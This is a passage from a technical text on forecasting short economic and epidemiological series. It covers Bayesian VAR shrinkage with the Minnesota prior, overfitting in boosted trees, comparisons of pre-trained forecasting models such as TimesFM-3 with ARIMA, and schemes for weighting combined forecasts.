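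Sometimes the level term is worth keeping. Consumption and income both drift upward, but consumption may tend to return to a stable relation with income. Econometricians call such series cointegrated. An error-correction model keeps the relation:

$$\Delta c_t = \alpha\,(c_{t-1} - \beta\, i_{t-1}) + \text{lagged changes} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $c$ and $i$ are the logarithms of consumption and income, with the constant left out. If consumption is 3% above its usual relation to income and $\alpha$ is −0.1, the first term lowers next quarter's growth by 0.3 percentage points. A VAR in changes omits this term. Chen and Wang (2026) note in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that such a VAR may still forecast short-run movements well, so the omission matters mainly at longer horizons.

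Detrending means subtracting an estimated trend, modeling the remainder and adding a forecast of the trend back. In *Dynamic Matrix Factor Model for GDELT Data*, Ampadu-Kissi-Owusu, Chen and colleagues detrended counts of political events before fitting a matrix factor model instead of a separate 20-series VAR for each country. In a rolling-origin test, a smoother that averages over past and future weeks would give the model data from after the forecast origin.

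### The Minnesota prior

Shrinkage keeps every coefficient but pulls each one toward a default. In Bayesian estimation, the forecaster writes down a prior distribution, which describes plausible values of the coefficients before seeing the data, and then combines it with the data. The usual prior for VARs is named after Minnesota, where Litterman worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In the version that Bańbura and colleagues set out, the coefficient $a_{ij,\ell}$ on lag $\ell$ of series $j$ in the equation for series $i$ has a normal prior with

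$$\mathbb{E}[a_{ij,\ell}] = \begin{cases}\delta_i & j=i,\ \ell=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{Var}[a_{ij,\ell}] = \begin{cases}\lambda^2/\ell^2 & j=i\\ \vartheta\,\dfrac{\lambda^2}{\ell^2}\,\dfrac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_j^2} & j\neq i\end{cases}$$

| Setting | What it does |
|---|---|
| $\delta_i$ | Default for a series' own first lag: 1 for a persistent series, 0 for one that returns quickly to its mean |
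| $\lambda$ | Overall tightness: at 0 the data have no influence, and at infinity the estimates equal least squares |
| $1/\ell^2$ | Pulls longer lags harder toward zero |
| $\vartheta$ | Between 0 and 1: smaller values pull the lags of other series harder toward zero |
| $\sigma_i^2/\sigma_j^2$ | Corrects for units and volatility, with each $\sigma^2$ usually taken from the residuals of a single-series autoregression |

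Setting $\delta_i$ to 1 for every series is a common mistake with growth rates, which rarely behave like random walks. Values between 0 and 1 are also possible. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) uses prior means of 0, 0.6 and 0.6 for the three series in its US model. Software packages define $\vartheta$ differently. Litterman multiplied the standard deviation for other series by 0.2, which corresponds to $\vartheta = 0.04$ in the formula above.

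With his settings and $\lambda = 0.2$, the coefficient on the first lag of another equally volatile series has a prior standard deviation of 0.04. Suppose least squares estimates this coefficient at 0.30 with a standard error of 0.12. Considering this coefficient alone, the combined estimate is the average of 0.30 and the default of zero, weighted by the inverse of their variances, which is 0.03. If the standard error were 0.02, the combined estimate would be 0.24. The forecaster can get the same effect for the whole system by adding artificial rows to the data and running ordinary least squares.

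Litterman tried the prior on seven quarterly US series with six lags, or 43 coefficients per equation, and forecast 1971 to 1975. Without the prior, the root mean squared error for growth in gross national product (GNP), averaged over forecasts one to eight quarters ahead, was 1.20 times that of a no-change forecast. With the prior, the ratio fell to 0.70. It fell from 1.62 to 0.76 for unemployment and from 1.39 to 1.13 for investment, which was still worse than the no-change forecast. The results with the prior use $\lambda = 0.2$, which he could identify as the best value only afterwards, though values from 0.1 to 0.5 gave similar results.

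Bańbura and colleagues applied the idea to 131 series, with 1,704 coefficients per equation and ten years of monthly data. They lowered $\lambda$ as the model grew, so that every version fitted the pre-1970 data about as closely as a three-series VAR estimated by least squares. The table gives their MSEs relative to the random walk with drift.

| Series in the VAR | $\lambda$ | Employment, 1 month | Employment, 12 months | Federal funds rate, 12 months |
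|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ∞ | 1.14 | 1.02 | 2.59 |
| 7 | 0.262 | 0.67 | 1.21 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.48 |
| 131 | 0.035 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.93 |

Twenty series were enough to achieve most of the gain. For the interest rate, shrinkage alone was not enough, but adding a second prior cut the largest model's ratio at 12 months from 1.93 to 0.92. This prior pulls the level term from the previous subsection toward zero without removing it. *Replication*, by the software vendor Aptech, used data up to January 2026 and found that, with suitable shrinkage, accuracy does not deteriorate as the number of series rises from 3 to 68, which is a weaker result than an improvement.

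The Bayesian VAR does less well against a tougher benchmark. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) forecast 123 monthly US series from 1999 to 2024, using only the figures published by each date and leaving out the first half of 2020. It divided each model's root mean squared error by that of a one-lag autoregression for the same series. The Bayesian VAR's median ratio was 0.991 at one month and 1.029 at twelve, and the share of series on which it beat the autoregression fell from 53% to 17%. Chronos-2, a pre-trained model, had median ratios of 0.977 and 0.996. Much of the contrast with the earlier study probably comes from the benchmark, because an autoregression accounts for the persistence of employment growth, which a random walk with drift ignores.

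### Lasso penalties, factors and shared coefficients

The lasso adds a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, $\gamma\sum|b_j|$, to the sum of squared errors. This sets many coefficients exactly to zero. The forecaster chooses the $\gamma$ that best forecasts a stretch of earlier data. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2023) describes a variant that can also remove all the lags of a predictor together, which suits a VAR better than scattered zeros.

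The lasso suits systems where only a few coefficients matter. When many series carry nearly the same information, it may keep one of them almost arbitrarily, while the Minnesota prior spreads small weights over all of them. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, compared priors of both kinds on US data and found that which kind did better depended on the variable and the period. If the history is long enough to test both, there is no good reason to choose between them in advance.

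Factor models compress the series into a few weighted averages that capture most of their joint movement. A VAR on two factors with four lags has nine coefficients per equation, however many series the factors summarize. The VAR still needs a sensible number of lags. When Bańbura and colleagues added three factors to their three-series VAR, the ratio for employment at the one-month horizon was 0.52 with lags chosen by the BIC and 3.02 with 13 lags.

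If the same series are available for many regions, the regions can share coefficients. Fifty regions with 96 usable weeks each supply 4,800 rows for estimating one set of coefficients. An autoregression in Flusion, an influenza forecasting system, pools locations this way. The rows contain less information than 4,800 independent rows would, because one shock often hits many regions in the same week. Pooling also adds bias where regions behave differently. A compromise is to share the slopes and give each region its own constant, but Babii and colleagues warn that even the extra constants sometimes do more harm than good.

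### When a VAR beats separate ARIMA models

A VAR is worth using instead of separate ARIMA models only if the past of one series improves the forecast of another, given the other's own past. Econometricians call this Granger causality, though it doesn't establish what would happen if someone intervened. Correlation within the same week isn't enough, because if two series always jump together, neither can be used to predict the other's jump in advance.

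The improvement must also offset the error from estimating the extra coefficients. With 96 usable weeks, adding four lags of one other series to a four-lag autoregression raises the error factor from 1.06 to 1.10, so the new series has to remove at least 4% of the remaining error variance. If all 19 other series were added by least squares, they would have to remove 84% of it.

A standard test checks whether the coefficients on another series' lags are all zero. It is easy to overuse, because twenty series make 380 ordered pairs, and at the 5% level about 19 of them will look helpful by chance even if none are. A rolling-origin comparison of the VAR with separate ARIMA models shows more directly whether the other series improve the forecasts.

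The most accurate model often differs from series to series, and a forecaster can use a different one for each. Litterman compared his shrunken VAR with single-series models for 1976 to 1979. Eight quarters ahead, the VAR's MSE for inflation was 1.51, against 2.77 for ARIMA and 4.54 for a plain six-lag autoregression. For unemployment, its MSE was 0.96, lower than ARIMA's 1.49 but about twice the autoregression's 0.46. In tests by Carriero and colleagues, the Bayesian VAR's error one month ahead was 0.81 times that of the one-lag autoregression for unemployment and 0.86 times for payroll employment, but 1.56 times for the federal funds rate.

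The Minnesota prior makes the choice less stark by shrinking each equation toward a single-series autoregression, as *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains. With a small $\vartheta$, the VAR's forecasts will be close to those of separate autoregressions unless the data strongly support a link between series. This protects accuracy, but the VAR then adds little to a blend that already contains an ARIMA model.

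### Several periods ahead, and across a break

Beyond the first period, a VAR runs on its own forecasts. Take consumption and income growth, measured as deviations from their averages, with these fitted equations:

$$\hat c_{t+1} = 0.3\,c_t + 0.4\,i_t, \qquad \hat i_{t+1} = 0.5\,i_t$$

If consumption growth is now average and income growth is 2 points below average, the forecasts for next quarter are 0.8 points below average for consumption growth and 1 point below for income growth. Putting both into the first equation gives a consumption forecast of 0.64 points below average for the following quarter. Repeating the process gives 0.39 points below for the quarter after that, and later forecasts continue back toward the average. The forecaster has to forecast every series, even if only one is of interest, and a poor income equation will make the consumption forecast less accurate from the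 second quarter on.

Errors in the coefficients also compound over the forecast horizon. If a deviation shrinks to 90% of its size each month but the estimate is 95%, the model will forecast that 54% of it remains after a year instead of 28%. In the overfitted seven-series VAR of Bańbura and colleagues, the MSE ratio for employment rose from 7.56 at one month to 22.3 at twelve, and for the federal funds rate from 6.39 to 47.1.

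A structural break causes a different problem, because the model's forecasts return to an average that no longer holds. Suppose a series has averaged 2, its coefficient on its own last value is 0.5, and its level shifts permanently to 5. The model forecasts 3.5, then 2.75, then 2.4, as if the shift were temporary. It repeats this error every period until enough new data change the estimates. In a VAR the error also spreads to the other series, because their equations use the shifted series as an input, whereas separate ARIMA models confine it to one series.

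This happened during the inflation surge of 2021. *BISTRO*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on the bank's own pre-trained forecaster, reports that standard benchmarks mechanically projected a return to the mean while inflation stayed high. Similarly, Litterman's VAR projected that US inflation would accelerate in the early 1980s, when it fell sharply. The model's root mean squared error for the price level eight quarters ahead was 8.0%, compared with 4.2% to 4.3% for three commercial forecasters. A break may not fully explain that error. When Litterman later added the dollar's exchange rate and stock prices, the one-year-ahead error fell by 32%, so the model had also been missing useful inputs.

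A short history rarely leaves enough data after a break to refit the VAR. If the break came in week 80 of 100, the 20 remaining weeks can't identify the 21 coefficients in each equation of a one-lag VAR with 20 series. The date of the break may also be unclear. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) applied eight tests for a single break to 119 monthly US series running to September 2025. Four put the break in June 2020, two put it in April 2022 and two found none. Differencing the shifted series, or shrinking more strongly toward a no-change default, is usually safer than relying on one date.

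### Checks before blending

The first check is stability. Software reports either the eigenvalues of the fitted system, which should all be below one in absolute value, or the roots of its lag polynomial, which should all be above one in absolute value. The two conventions are easy to mix up. Even an eigenvalue of 1.02 multiplies a deviation by 2.8 over 52 weeks. An eigenvalue close to one is normal for series in levels. For growth rates, it may be a sign that the mean shifted during the sample.

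If the residuals are correlated with past residuals from their own or other series, the model has missed a predictable pattern, and another lag or a seasonal term may help. With 96 residuals, about one correlation in twenty will fall outside ±0.2 by chance, which for 20 series means about 20 of the 400 correlations at the first lag. Correlation between the residuals of different equations in the same week is normal and doesn't harm point forecasts. Uncorrelated residuals are only weak evidence that the model will forecast well. In the 81-coefficient VAR, overfitting would shrink the residual variance to about 16% of the true error variance, making the fit look much better than it is.

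Only a rolling-origin test exposes that kind of failure. The forecaster should compare the VAR with a no-change forecast, and preferably with an autoregression too, separately for each series and horizon, because an average over series can hide a bad result. Without the extra prior, the 131-series VAR of Bańbura and colleagues beat the random walk with drift on employment at every reported horizon, but lost to it on the federal funds rate at six and twelve months. Given those results, a forecaster could put the VAR's employment forecasts into a blend and use a single-series model for the interest rate.

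## Fitting the learned model to a short history

The number of coefficients is a fairly good guide to whether a VAR is too large for its history. It is less reliable for a learned model, whose flexibility also depends on the depth of its trees, the strength of any penalties and the length of training. A forecaster therefore has to check the learned model's forecasts for overfitting.

### How boosted trees fit noise

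Suppose a weekly series is pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$ around a constant mean, so that no forecast can beat the mean. A decision tree's forecast is the average outcome in one of its final groups of training weeks, called leaves. With $k$ weeks per leaf, that average has a variance of $\sigma^2/k$ around the true mean. If the divisions were unrelated to the outcomes, the expected squared errors would be

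$$\text{training data: } \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right), \qquad \text{new data: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With 24 weeks per leaf, the training error is 0.96 times the noise variance and the error on new data is 1.04 times. With three weeks per leaf, they are 0.67 and 1.33 times. With one week per leaf, the tree reproduces the training data perfectly, but its error on new data is twice the noise variance. A real tree usually does worse on new data than this at a given leaf size, because the fitting algorithm picks the divisions that best separate high outcomes from low ones. In pure noise, these differences are due to chance, so picking divisions this way lowers the training error but pushes the leaf averages further from the true mean.

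Boosting can overfit even when the pattern is real. Suppose a leaf contains four weeks in which the outcome's true average is 1 point above the overall mean, with noise of standard deviation 2. The observed average of the four weeks then has a variance of 1 around its true value. Suppose also that the forecast starts at the overall mean, and that every round of boosting uses this same leaf and moves the forecast a tenth of the remaining distance to the leaf's observed average.

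| Rounds | Share of distance covered | Squared bias | Variance | Reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Seven rounds of training halve the reducible error. After 50 rounds, that error is almost as large as it was before training, but it now comes from variance instead of bias. The training error falls in every round, so it doesn't indicate when to stop.

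### Signs of overfitting in a rolling-origin test

The first sign of overfitting is a gap between training error and test error at the same forecast dates. A small gap is normal. By the least-squares formulas, an autoregression with five coefficients and 96 weeks of data should have a test error about 11% above its training error. The tree with three weeks per leaf has a test error twice its training error. A structural break also opens a gap, but usually in both models, so comparing their gaps helps distinguish a break from overfitting.

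Another sign is disagreement between random seeds. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can give different forecasts. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured this for pre-trained networks that they trained further on one series at a time. With at most 5% of the training data, the standard deviation of MASE across three seeds averaged 0.095 when they updated every weight and 0.058 when they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA). On a series of hospital data, updating every weight of one network raised its MASE from 1.22 to 20 or more in several runs.

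A model whose forecasts agree across random seeds can still have high variance. ARIMA gives the same forecast every time it is fitted to the same data, but a different sample would change its coefficients. To see the variance that comes from the sample, the forecaster has to refit the model on different training data.

To estimate the model's variance, the forecaster can arrange the history as a table, with past values and the following outcome in each row. The forecaster then draws blocks of consecutive rows at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the original. Blocks preserve some of the dependence between neighbouring weeks. The forecaster refits the model to the new table with a new seed, forecasts from the same latest readings, and repeats the procedure perhaps 50 times. The variance of the 50 forecasts is a rough estimate and probably too low, because every resample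 comes from one history, and a history without a recession cannot show how a recession would have changed the model. Refitting on separate, shorter windows overstates the variance instead, since a model fitted to half the data has roughly twice the variance.

Bias is harder to measure, because nobody observes the best possible forecast. In the earlier example of a biased VAR and a variable network, with an irreducible error of 20, the VAR would have a test MSE of 30 and the network one of 29. Refitting would give variances of 1 and 9. Subtracting them leaves 29 for the VAR and 20 for the network, each the sum of squared bias and irreducible error. Irreducible error is the same for both models, so the VAR's squared bias must be larger by 9, but the forecaster couldn't tell whether the squared biases were 9 and 0 or 15 and 6. With only a few dozen test dates, even the estimate of the difference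 would be very imprecise.

### Regularisation, early stopping and bagging

Regularisation restricts a model before or during training. For a network, it usually means a penalty on large weights, and for trees, a limit on depth or a minimum number of rows per leaf. As with the Minnesota prior, the forecaster accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance.

Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling, which in the boosting example would be near the seventh round. The held-out data should be the last part of the training period and must end before the forecast date. With a short history of 96 weeks, holding out 16 leaves only 80 for fitting, and 16 errors are a noisy basis for choosing when to stop. A reasonable compromise is to average the best number of rounds over several held-out periods, then refit on all 96 weeks using that average.

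Neither remedy fixes a badly posed problem. Jerome and Simon fitted boosted trees to raw levels, which had the worst average MASE of their four classical baselines, 2.43 against 1.64 for ARIMA. They attribute this to the trees' inability to extrapolate a trend. Differencing the series first would have helped more than a stronger penalty.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, fits the model to many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts. If each of $B$ forecasts has variance $v$ across training samples, and any two have correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

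$$v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{B}\right)$$

Averaging more refits removes only the variance that the refits do not share. Suppose each refit of the network with a variance of 9 has that same variance, and the correlation between refits is 0.5. Averaging 20 refits then reduces the variance to about 4.7, as low as the reducible error of the best blend of the VAR and a single network. Adding the VAR to the averaged network still helps, reducing the reducible error to about 3.2, but the VAR's optimal weight falls from 0.47 to 0.32. A forecaster who blends a VAR with a single network run may therefore credit the VAR with a gain that averaging several runs would also have achieved.

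### Training one model on many series

A learned model can also be trained on data from other series. The forecaster puts every series on a common scale, stacks their rows in one table and fits a single model. In the earlier 50-region example, a tree with 24 rows in each leaf can have 200 leaves when fitted to all 4,800 rows, compared with four when fitted to one region's 96 rows. Shocks shared across regions again reduce the gain.

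Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, credit this approach with contributing to the top results in the M4 and M5 forecasting competitions. The influenza system Flusion also gained from extra training data. The approach works less well for a small, varied collection of series. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Improving Forecasts for Heterogeneous Time Series by "Averaging"*, summarise earlier work showing that a shared model can in principle match separate models even when the series are unrelated. But the shared model may then have to be very complex, and it needs many observations in total. For such collections, they propose finding longer series that resemble the short one, using the models already fitted to those series to forecast the short one, and averaging the forecasts, which keeps each model simple.

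### From learning curves to pre-trained models

Before pre-trained models, the usual advice was to collect more data. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) found support for this advice in learning curves, which plot accuracy against the length of the history. For forecasts one step ahead, statistical methods had better average ranks on histories of up to 144 observations, and learned methods overtook them on longer histories.

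The advantage was small and did not extend to longer horizons. Averaged over all lengths of history, the best learned method ranked 5.11 out of ten for one-step forecasts, and ARIMA ranked 5.26. For forecasts of the next 18 steps, ARIMA ranked best at 4.77, and the two groups performed about equally even with close to 1,000 observations. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that the learned methods may have needed still more data, or a better procedure than feeding their own forecasts back as inputs. They did not test neural networks or boosted trees. Learned methods could do clearly worse on much shorter series. Neubauer and Filzmoser cite a study of crime in Mexico, with 14 to 21 observations per series, in which moving averages and ARIMA beat neural networks.

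Pre-trained models, which can forecast a new series without refitting (zero-shot forecasting), changed this comparison. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, has about 330 million weights and was trained on more than a trillion data points. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, rank it first among zero-shot models on three public benchmarks. On one of these, GIFT-Eval, its error was 0.67 times that of a seasonal no-change forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. However, public benchmarks can overstate a model's accuracy if the model has trained on the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* cites an audit of 401 evaluation datasets, of which only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data.

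Jerome and Simon tested how much history a classical method needs to catch up with a pre-trained model. They reduced each of 30 datasets to one series and trained ARIMA, exponential smoothing and boosted trees on between 2% and 100% of the training data, with a seasonal no-change forecast as a fourth baseline. The best pre-trained model stayed ahead at every training length on 16 series. A classical method needed at most 5% of the data to catch up on six series, most of them smooth and persistent, and at least 20% on the other eight.

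For short histories, the results varied widely. With 26 quarters of training data from the M3 competition, the best pre-trained model had a MASE of 0.279 and ARIMA had 0.564. With 49 months from the same competition, the best pre-trained model had 2.061 and ARIMA had 0.602. Each figure averages at most five forecast windows, so either result could be partly luck. In the tests on small fractions of the data, the design favoured pre-trained models because they took in the whole history, up to their input limits, while the classical methods could estimate coefficients only from the fraction.

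Training a pre-trained model further on a short series can bring overfitting back. Further training with LoRA raised the error by between 10% and 52% on six of Jerome and Simon's short series. But Laglil, Pracca and colleagues found that further training consistently improved accuracy on their datasets (*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, 2026). The safest course is to keep the original model as a benchmark and use the retrained one only if it beats the original in a rolling-origin test.

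At each forecast date, Carriero and colleagues fit econometric models to the available data, simulate artificial series from them and train their pre-trained model further on those series rather than directly on the short history. They can simulate as many series as they want, but the network can learn the econometric models' errors. A VAR might then add less to a blend, because its forecasts and the network's would share some errors.

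### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

*Foundation or Formula?* simulated 7,200 new series to avoid testing on data the model may have seen in training. Four of the nine processes used were ARIMA processes, one of them seasonal. The other five were a seasonal exponential-smoothing process, a series with a sudden change in level, growth that levels off, demand that is usually zero, and an autoregression with changing volatility. For each process, the study generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations) and forecast the next 12 steps. It compared TimesFM-3 with automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, the theta method (a form of exponential smoothing with drift), an equal average of those three, and a seasonal no-change forecast.

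TimesFM-3 had the lowest mean MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, automatic ARIMA in 10, and the other methods in the rest. Four of those 16 were for intermittent demand, where always forecasting zero would have had an even lower MASE. TimesFM-3 did better on prediction intervals, with the best score in 22 combinations.

TimesFM-3's main advantage was that it rarely did badly. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, whereas automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was 2.22 and every other classical method's was higher. The other four pre-trained models in the study lacked this advantage, with worst ratios ranging from 2.18 to 3.06.

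Automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing did worst with 24 observations of a series that repeats every 12. Two cycles were too few to estimate a seasonal pattern, so the software almost always chose a non-seasonal model. On data from an exponential-smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal no-change forecast. A forecaster who knows that the data are monthly can avoid this failure without a neural network. With at least four cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA process.

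On the same process, one weak member spoiled the average. With 200 observations, the MASE was 0.89 for ARIMA, 1.09 for exponential smoothing and 4.16 for theta, which assumed a fixed seasonal pattern although the true one drifted. The equally weighted average of the three scored 1.70, nearly twice ARIMA's error. But a weak member isn't always harmful. On 48 observations of growth that levels off, the three methods scored 1.08, 1.60 and 2.26, and their average scored 0.97, better than any of them.

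The study then tested the methods on 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 competition, using the competition's 18-month test period. To imitate short histories, it gave each method only the last 24, 48 or 96 observations. The table shows the mean MASE. TiRex and Chronos-Bolt are other pre-trained models, and the classical combination is again the average of theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

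| Method | Last 24 | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.158 | 1.023 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| Classical combination | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal no-change | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With 24 observations, TimesFM-3's error was about 5% below the classical combination's and 11% below ARIMA's. The study did not test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce. At 48 observations, the combination had caught up, and with the full history, typically 281 months, it tied with TimesFM-3. Here the statistical methods needed more data to catch up, the reverse of the 2019 learning curves.

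TimesFM-3 with full histories scored 0.862 on the competition's own metric, which combines two error measures relative to a simple benchmark. That put it level with the entries ranked fifth to seventh in 2018 and behind the top four, which included FFORMA and ES-RNN, two methods that combine statistical and learned components. The classical combination scored 0.868 and automatic ARIMA 0.891.

The ranking changed on recent macroeconomic data. Given 240 months of history up to December 2024, the methods forecast 101 US series for the following 18 months. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE at 0.540, compared with 0.556 for the classical combination and 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The medians of ARIMA and TimesFM-3 were close, at 0.411 and 0.426, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 had larger errors on a few series where it extended a recent movement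 too far, such as the 2024 fall in short-term interest rates. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports a similar result for German consumer prices. When Chronos-2 forecast each component from its own past, it was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and theta.

### When the learned model varies less

It is still fair to assume that a network or boosted trees trained from scratch on 96 weeks will have higher variance than the vector autoregression, but a good pre-trained model may have lower variance. Cutting the M4 histories to 24 observations raised automatic ARIMA's error by 25% and TimesFM-3's by 13%.

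Some of ARIMA's loss in such cases comes from choosing the model as well as from estimating it. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes in the simulations, with 24 observations, automatic selection raised the error by 10% to 14% compared with an ARIMA model given the true numbers of lags and differences. When given those numbers, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 combinations of process and length. In practice, forecasters don't know them, so selection adds variance to their forecasts.

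A pre-trained model still takes the history as input, so changing the earlier readings would usually change its forecast even if the latest few stayed the same. A longer input normally helps. When Meyer and colleagues cut their model's input to 64 observations, its error rose by 42% on hourly series, because 64 hours contain fewer than three daily cycles, but by only 3.7% on daily and less frequent series. On Covid deaths, however, the model was 22% more accurate with the last 64 observations than with all 182.

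Bias may be the larger danger. In a longer-horizon test in *Foundation or Formula?*, one simulated series had grown to a plateau near 200. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the 48th step, and two other pre-trained models also forecast a decline. Because 128 is an average over many simulated histories, the gap of about 72 is bias in the exact sense, and bagging would not remove it. Automatic ARIMA had less than a third of TimesFM-3's error on these series. A classical model might therefore help correct the pre-trained model's bias in a blend, even if it adds variance. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) cites a study of electricity load in which bagging, a regression on the forecasts and a correction based on past errors reduced both the variance and the bias of a pre-trained model's forecasts.

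*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested such a blend by averaging TTM, a small pre-trained network, with Log-HAR, a linear model that forecasts volatility from its recent daily, weekly and monthly averages. Across 50 assets, the equal-weight average had a lower mean loss than Log-HAR at all three horizons and was never worse than TTM. One step ahead, it was significantly better than Log-HAR on 35 assets, but it significantly beat TTM on no more than 12. Adding the network to the linear model helped much more often than the reverse. Volatility histories are usually long, so with only 96 weeks of data, a linear model could contribute more or less to the blend than it did here.

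## Choosing the weights

Weighting schemes range from equal weights, which require no estimation, to a regression that estimates a constant and a coefficient for each forecast. Estimating more parameters lets the weights move closer to the best ones, but it also adds variance, as extra lags do in a VAR.

If the VAR is the more accurate forecast in the earlier example, where the error standard deviations are 10 and 12 and the error correlation is 0.5, its MSE is 100. Equal weights reduce the MSE to 91, and the optimal weight of 0.32 on the learned model reduces it to 87.1. But the forecaster has to estimate the optimal weight, and with only a few dozen errors to estimate it from, the resulting inaccuracy can add more to the MSE than the 3.9 that the optimal weight would save over equal weights.

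### Which errors to use

Every scheme except equal weights and the median needs a record of past errors. Training errors are unsuitable because they understate how large an overfitted model's errors will be on new data. Suppose the VAR's MSE is 90 on its training data and 100 on new data, while the learned model's is 36 on its training data and 144 on new data. Weights inversely proportional to the training MSEs would give the learned model 0.71, instead of the 0.41 it would get from the new-data MSEs. The blend's MSE on new data would then be 106, worse than the VAR alone. In the extreme case, a tree with one week per leaf fits its training data perfectly, so a regression of the training outcomes on both models' fitted values gives the tree a coefficient of one and the VAR a coefficient of zero.

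Forecasters can use information criteria to set weights from the training data alone. Akaike weights, for example, are proportional to $\exp(-\Delta\text{AIC}_i/2)$, where $\Delta\text{AIC}_i$ is the gap between model $i$'s AIC and the lowest AIC in the set. They work for a set of ARIMA or exponential-smoothing models, but boosted trees have no clear number of coefficients to put into the AIC formula.

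The errors used to choose the weights should come from a rolling-origin test, in which the forecaster refits both models at every date and repeats any lag selection or early stopping. With 96 weeks of data and a first forecast made in week 60, this test gives 36 validation errors one week ahead and 33 four weeks ahead. Errors from early dates slightly understate the accuracy of a machine-learning model that is still improving quickly as its history grows. If a pre-trained model's training data included the series, its validation errors will overstate its accuracy.

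### Equal weights and the median

The simplest blend of $k$ forecasts is their average:

$$f_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i$$

Equal weighting does not account for the accuracy of the models or the correlation between their errors. It is suitable when the VAR and the learned model are similarly accurate, when the validation record is very short, or when a structural break has made that record unreliable. It has done well for such a crude rule. Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series of the M4 competition.

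The median of two forecasts equals their mean, so it becomes a separate option only when the forecaster adds a third, such as one from an ARIMA model. If the VAR forecasts growth of 1.0%, the ARIMA model 1.2% and a badly trained network 6.0%, the mean is 2.7% and the median 1.2%. The median protects against one wild forecast, but when all three are sensible it uses only the middle one and loses some of the benefit of averaging. Wang and colleagues cite one study that found the mean more accurate, two that found the median more accurate and one that found no significant difference.

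### Weights inverse to past error

The next scheme estimates one number for each model, its MSE on the validation dates:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\text{MSE}_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/\text{MSE}_j}$$

In the example, the learned model gets a weight of $100/244 = 0.41$. If the forecaster knows the true MSEs, the blend's MSE is 88.0, which achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement over equal weights. The weights are always positive and sum to one, and a modest error in either MSE changes them only a little. They are suitable when the VAR and the learned model clearly differ in accuracy but only a few dozen validation errors are available.

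Inverse-MSE weights ignore the correlation between errors, so they always give the weaker model some weight, even when it can only do harm. The variance formula for a blend shows when they beat the better forecast:

$$\rho < \frac{s_1\,(s_1^2+s_2^2)}{2\,s_2^3}$$

For standard deviations of 10 and 12 the limit is 0.71, between the limits of 0.65 for equal weights and 0.83 for optimal ones.

*Hybrid ensemble machine learning models* (Giudici, Mariani and Polinesi, 2026) includes an example that exceeds this limit. Two recurrent neural networks forecast daily Bitcoin prices in early 2018 with MSEs of 0.713 million and 1.279 million, and their equal average had an MSE of 0.794 million. These figures imply an error correlation of about 0.62, calculated without subtracting mean errors. Inverse-MSE weighting would have given the weaker network a weight of 0.36 and the combination an MSE of about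 0.729 million, still worse than the better network alone. The optimal weight on the weaker network, calculated with hindsight, was about 0.15, which would have produced an MSE only 2.5% below the better network's. An equal average of all five networks in the study had 2.7 times the MSE of the best one.

A more aggressive version of the scheme, which Wang and colleagues trace to Stock and Watson, makes the weights inversely proportional to a power of the MSE. A power of zero gives equal weights. In the example, a power of two gives the learned model a weight of 0.33, which is almost exactly optimal, but it makes the weights nearly as sensitive to errors in the estimated MSEs as the optimal weights are.

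### Optimal weights

Optimal weights use the full covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the component errors, which contains their variances and covariances:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For two forecasts this is the formula for $w^*$ derived earlier. The forecaster can estimate it with a regression that has one coefficient and no constant:

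$$y_t - f_{1,t} = w\,(f_{2,t}-f_{1,t}) + \varepsilon_t$$

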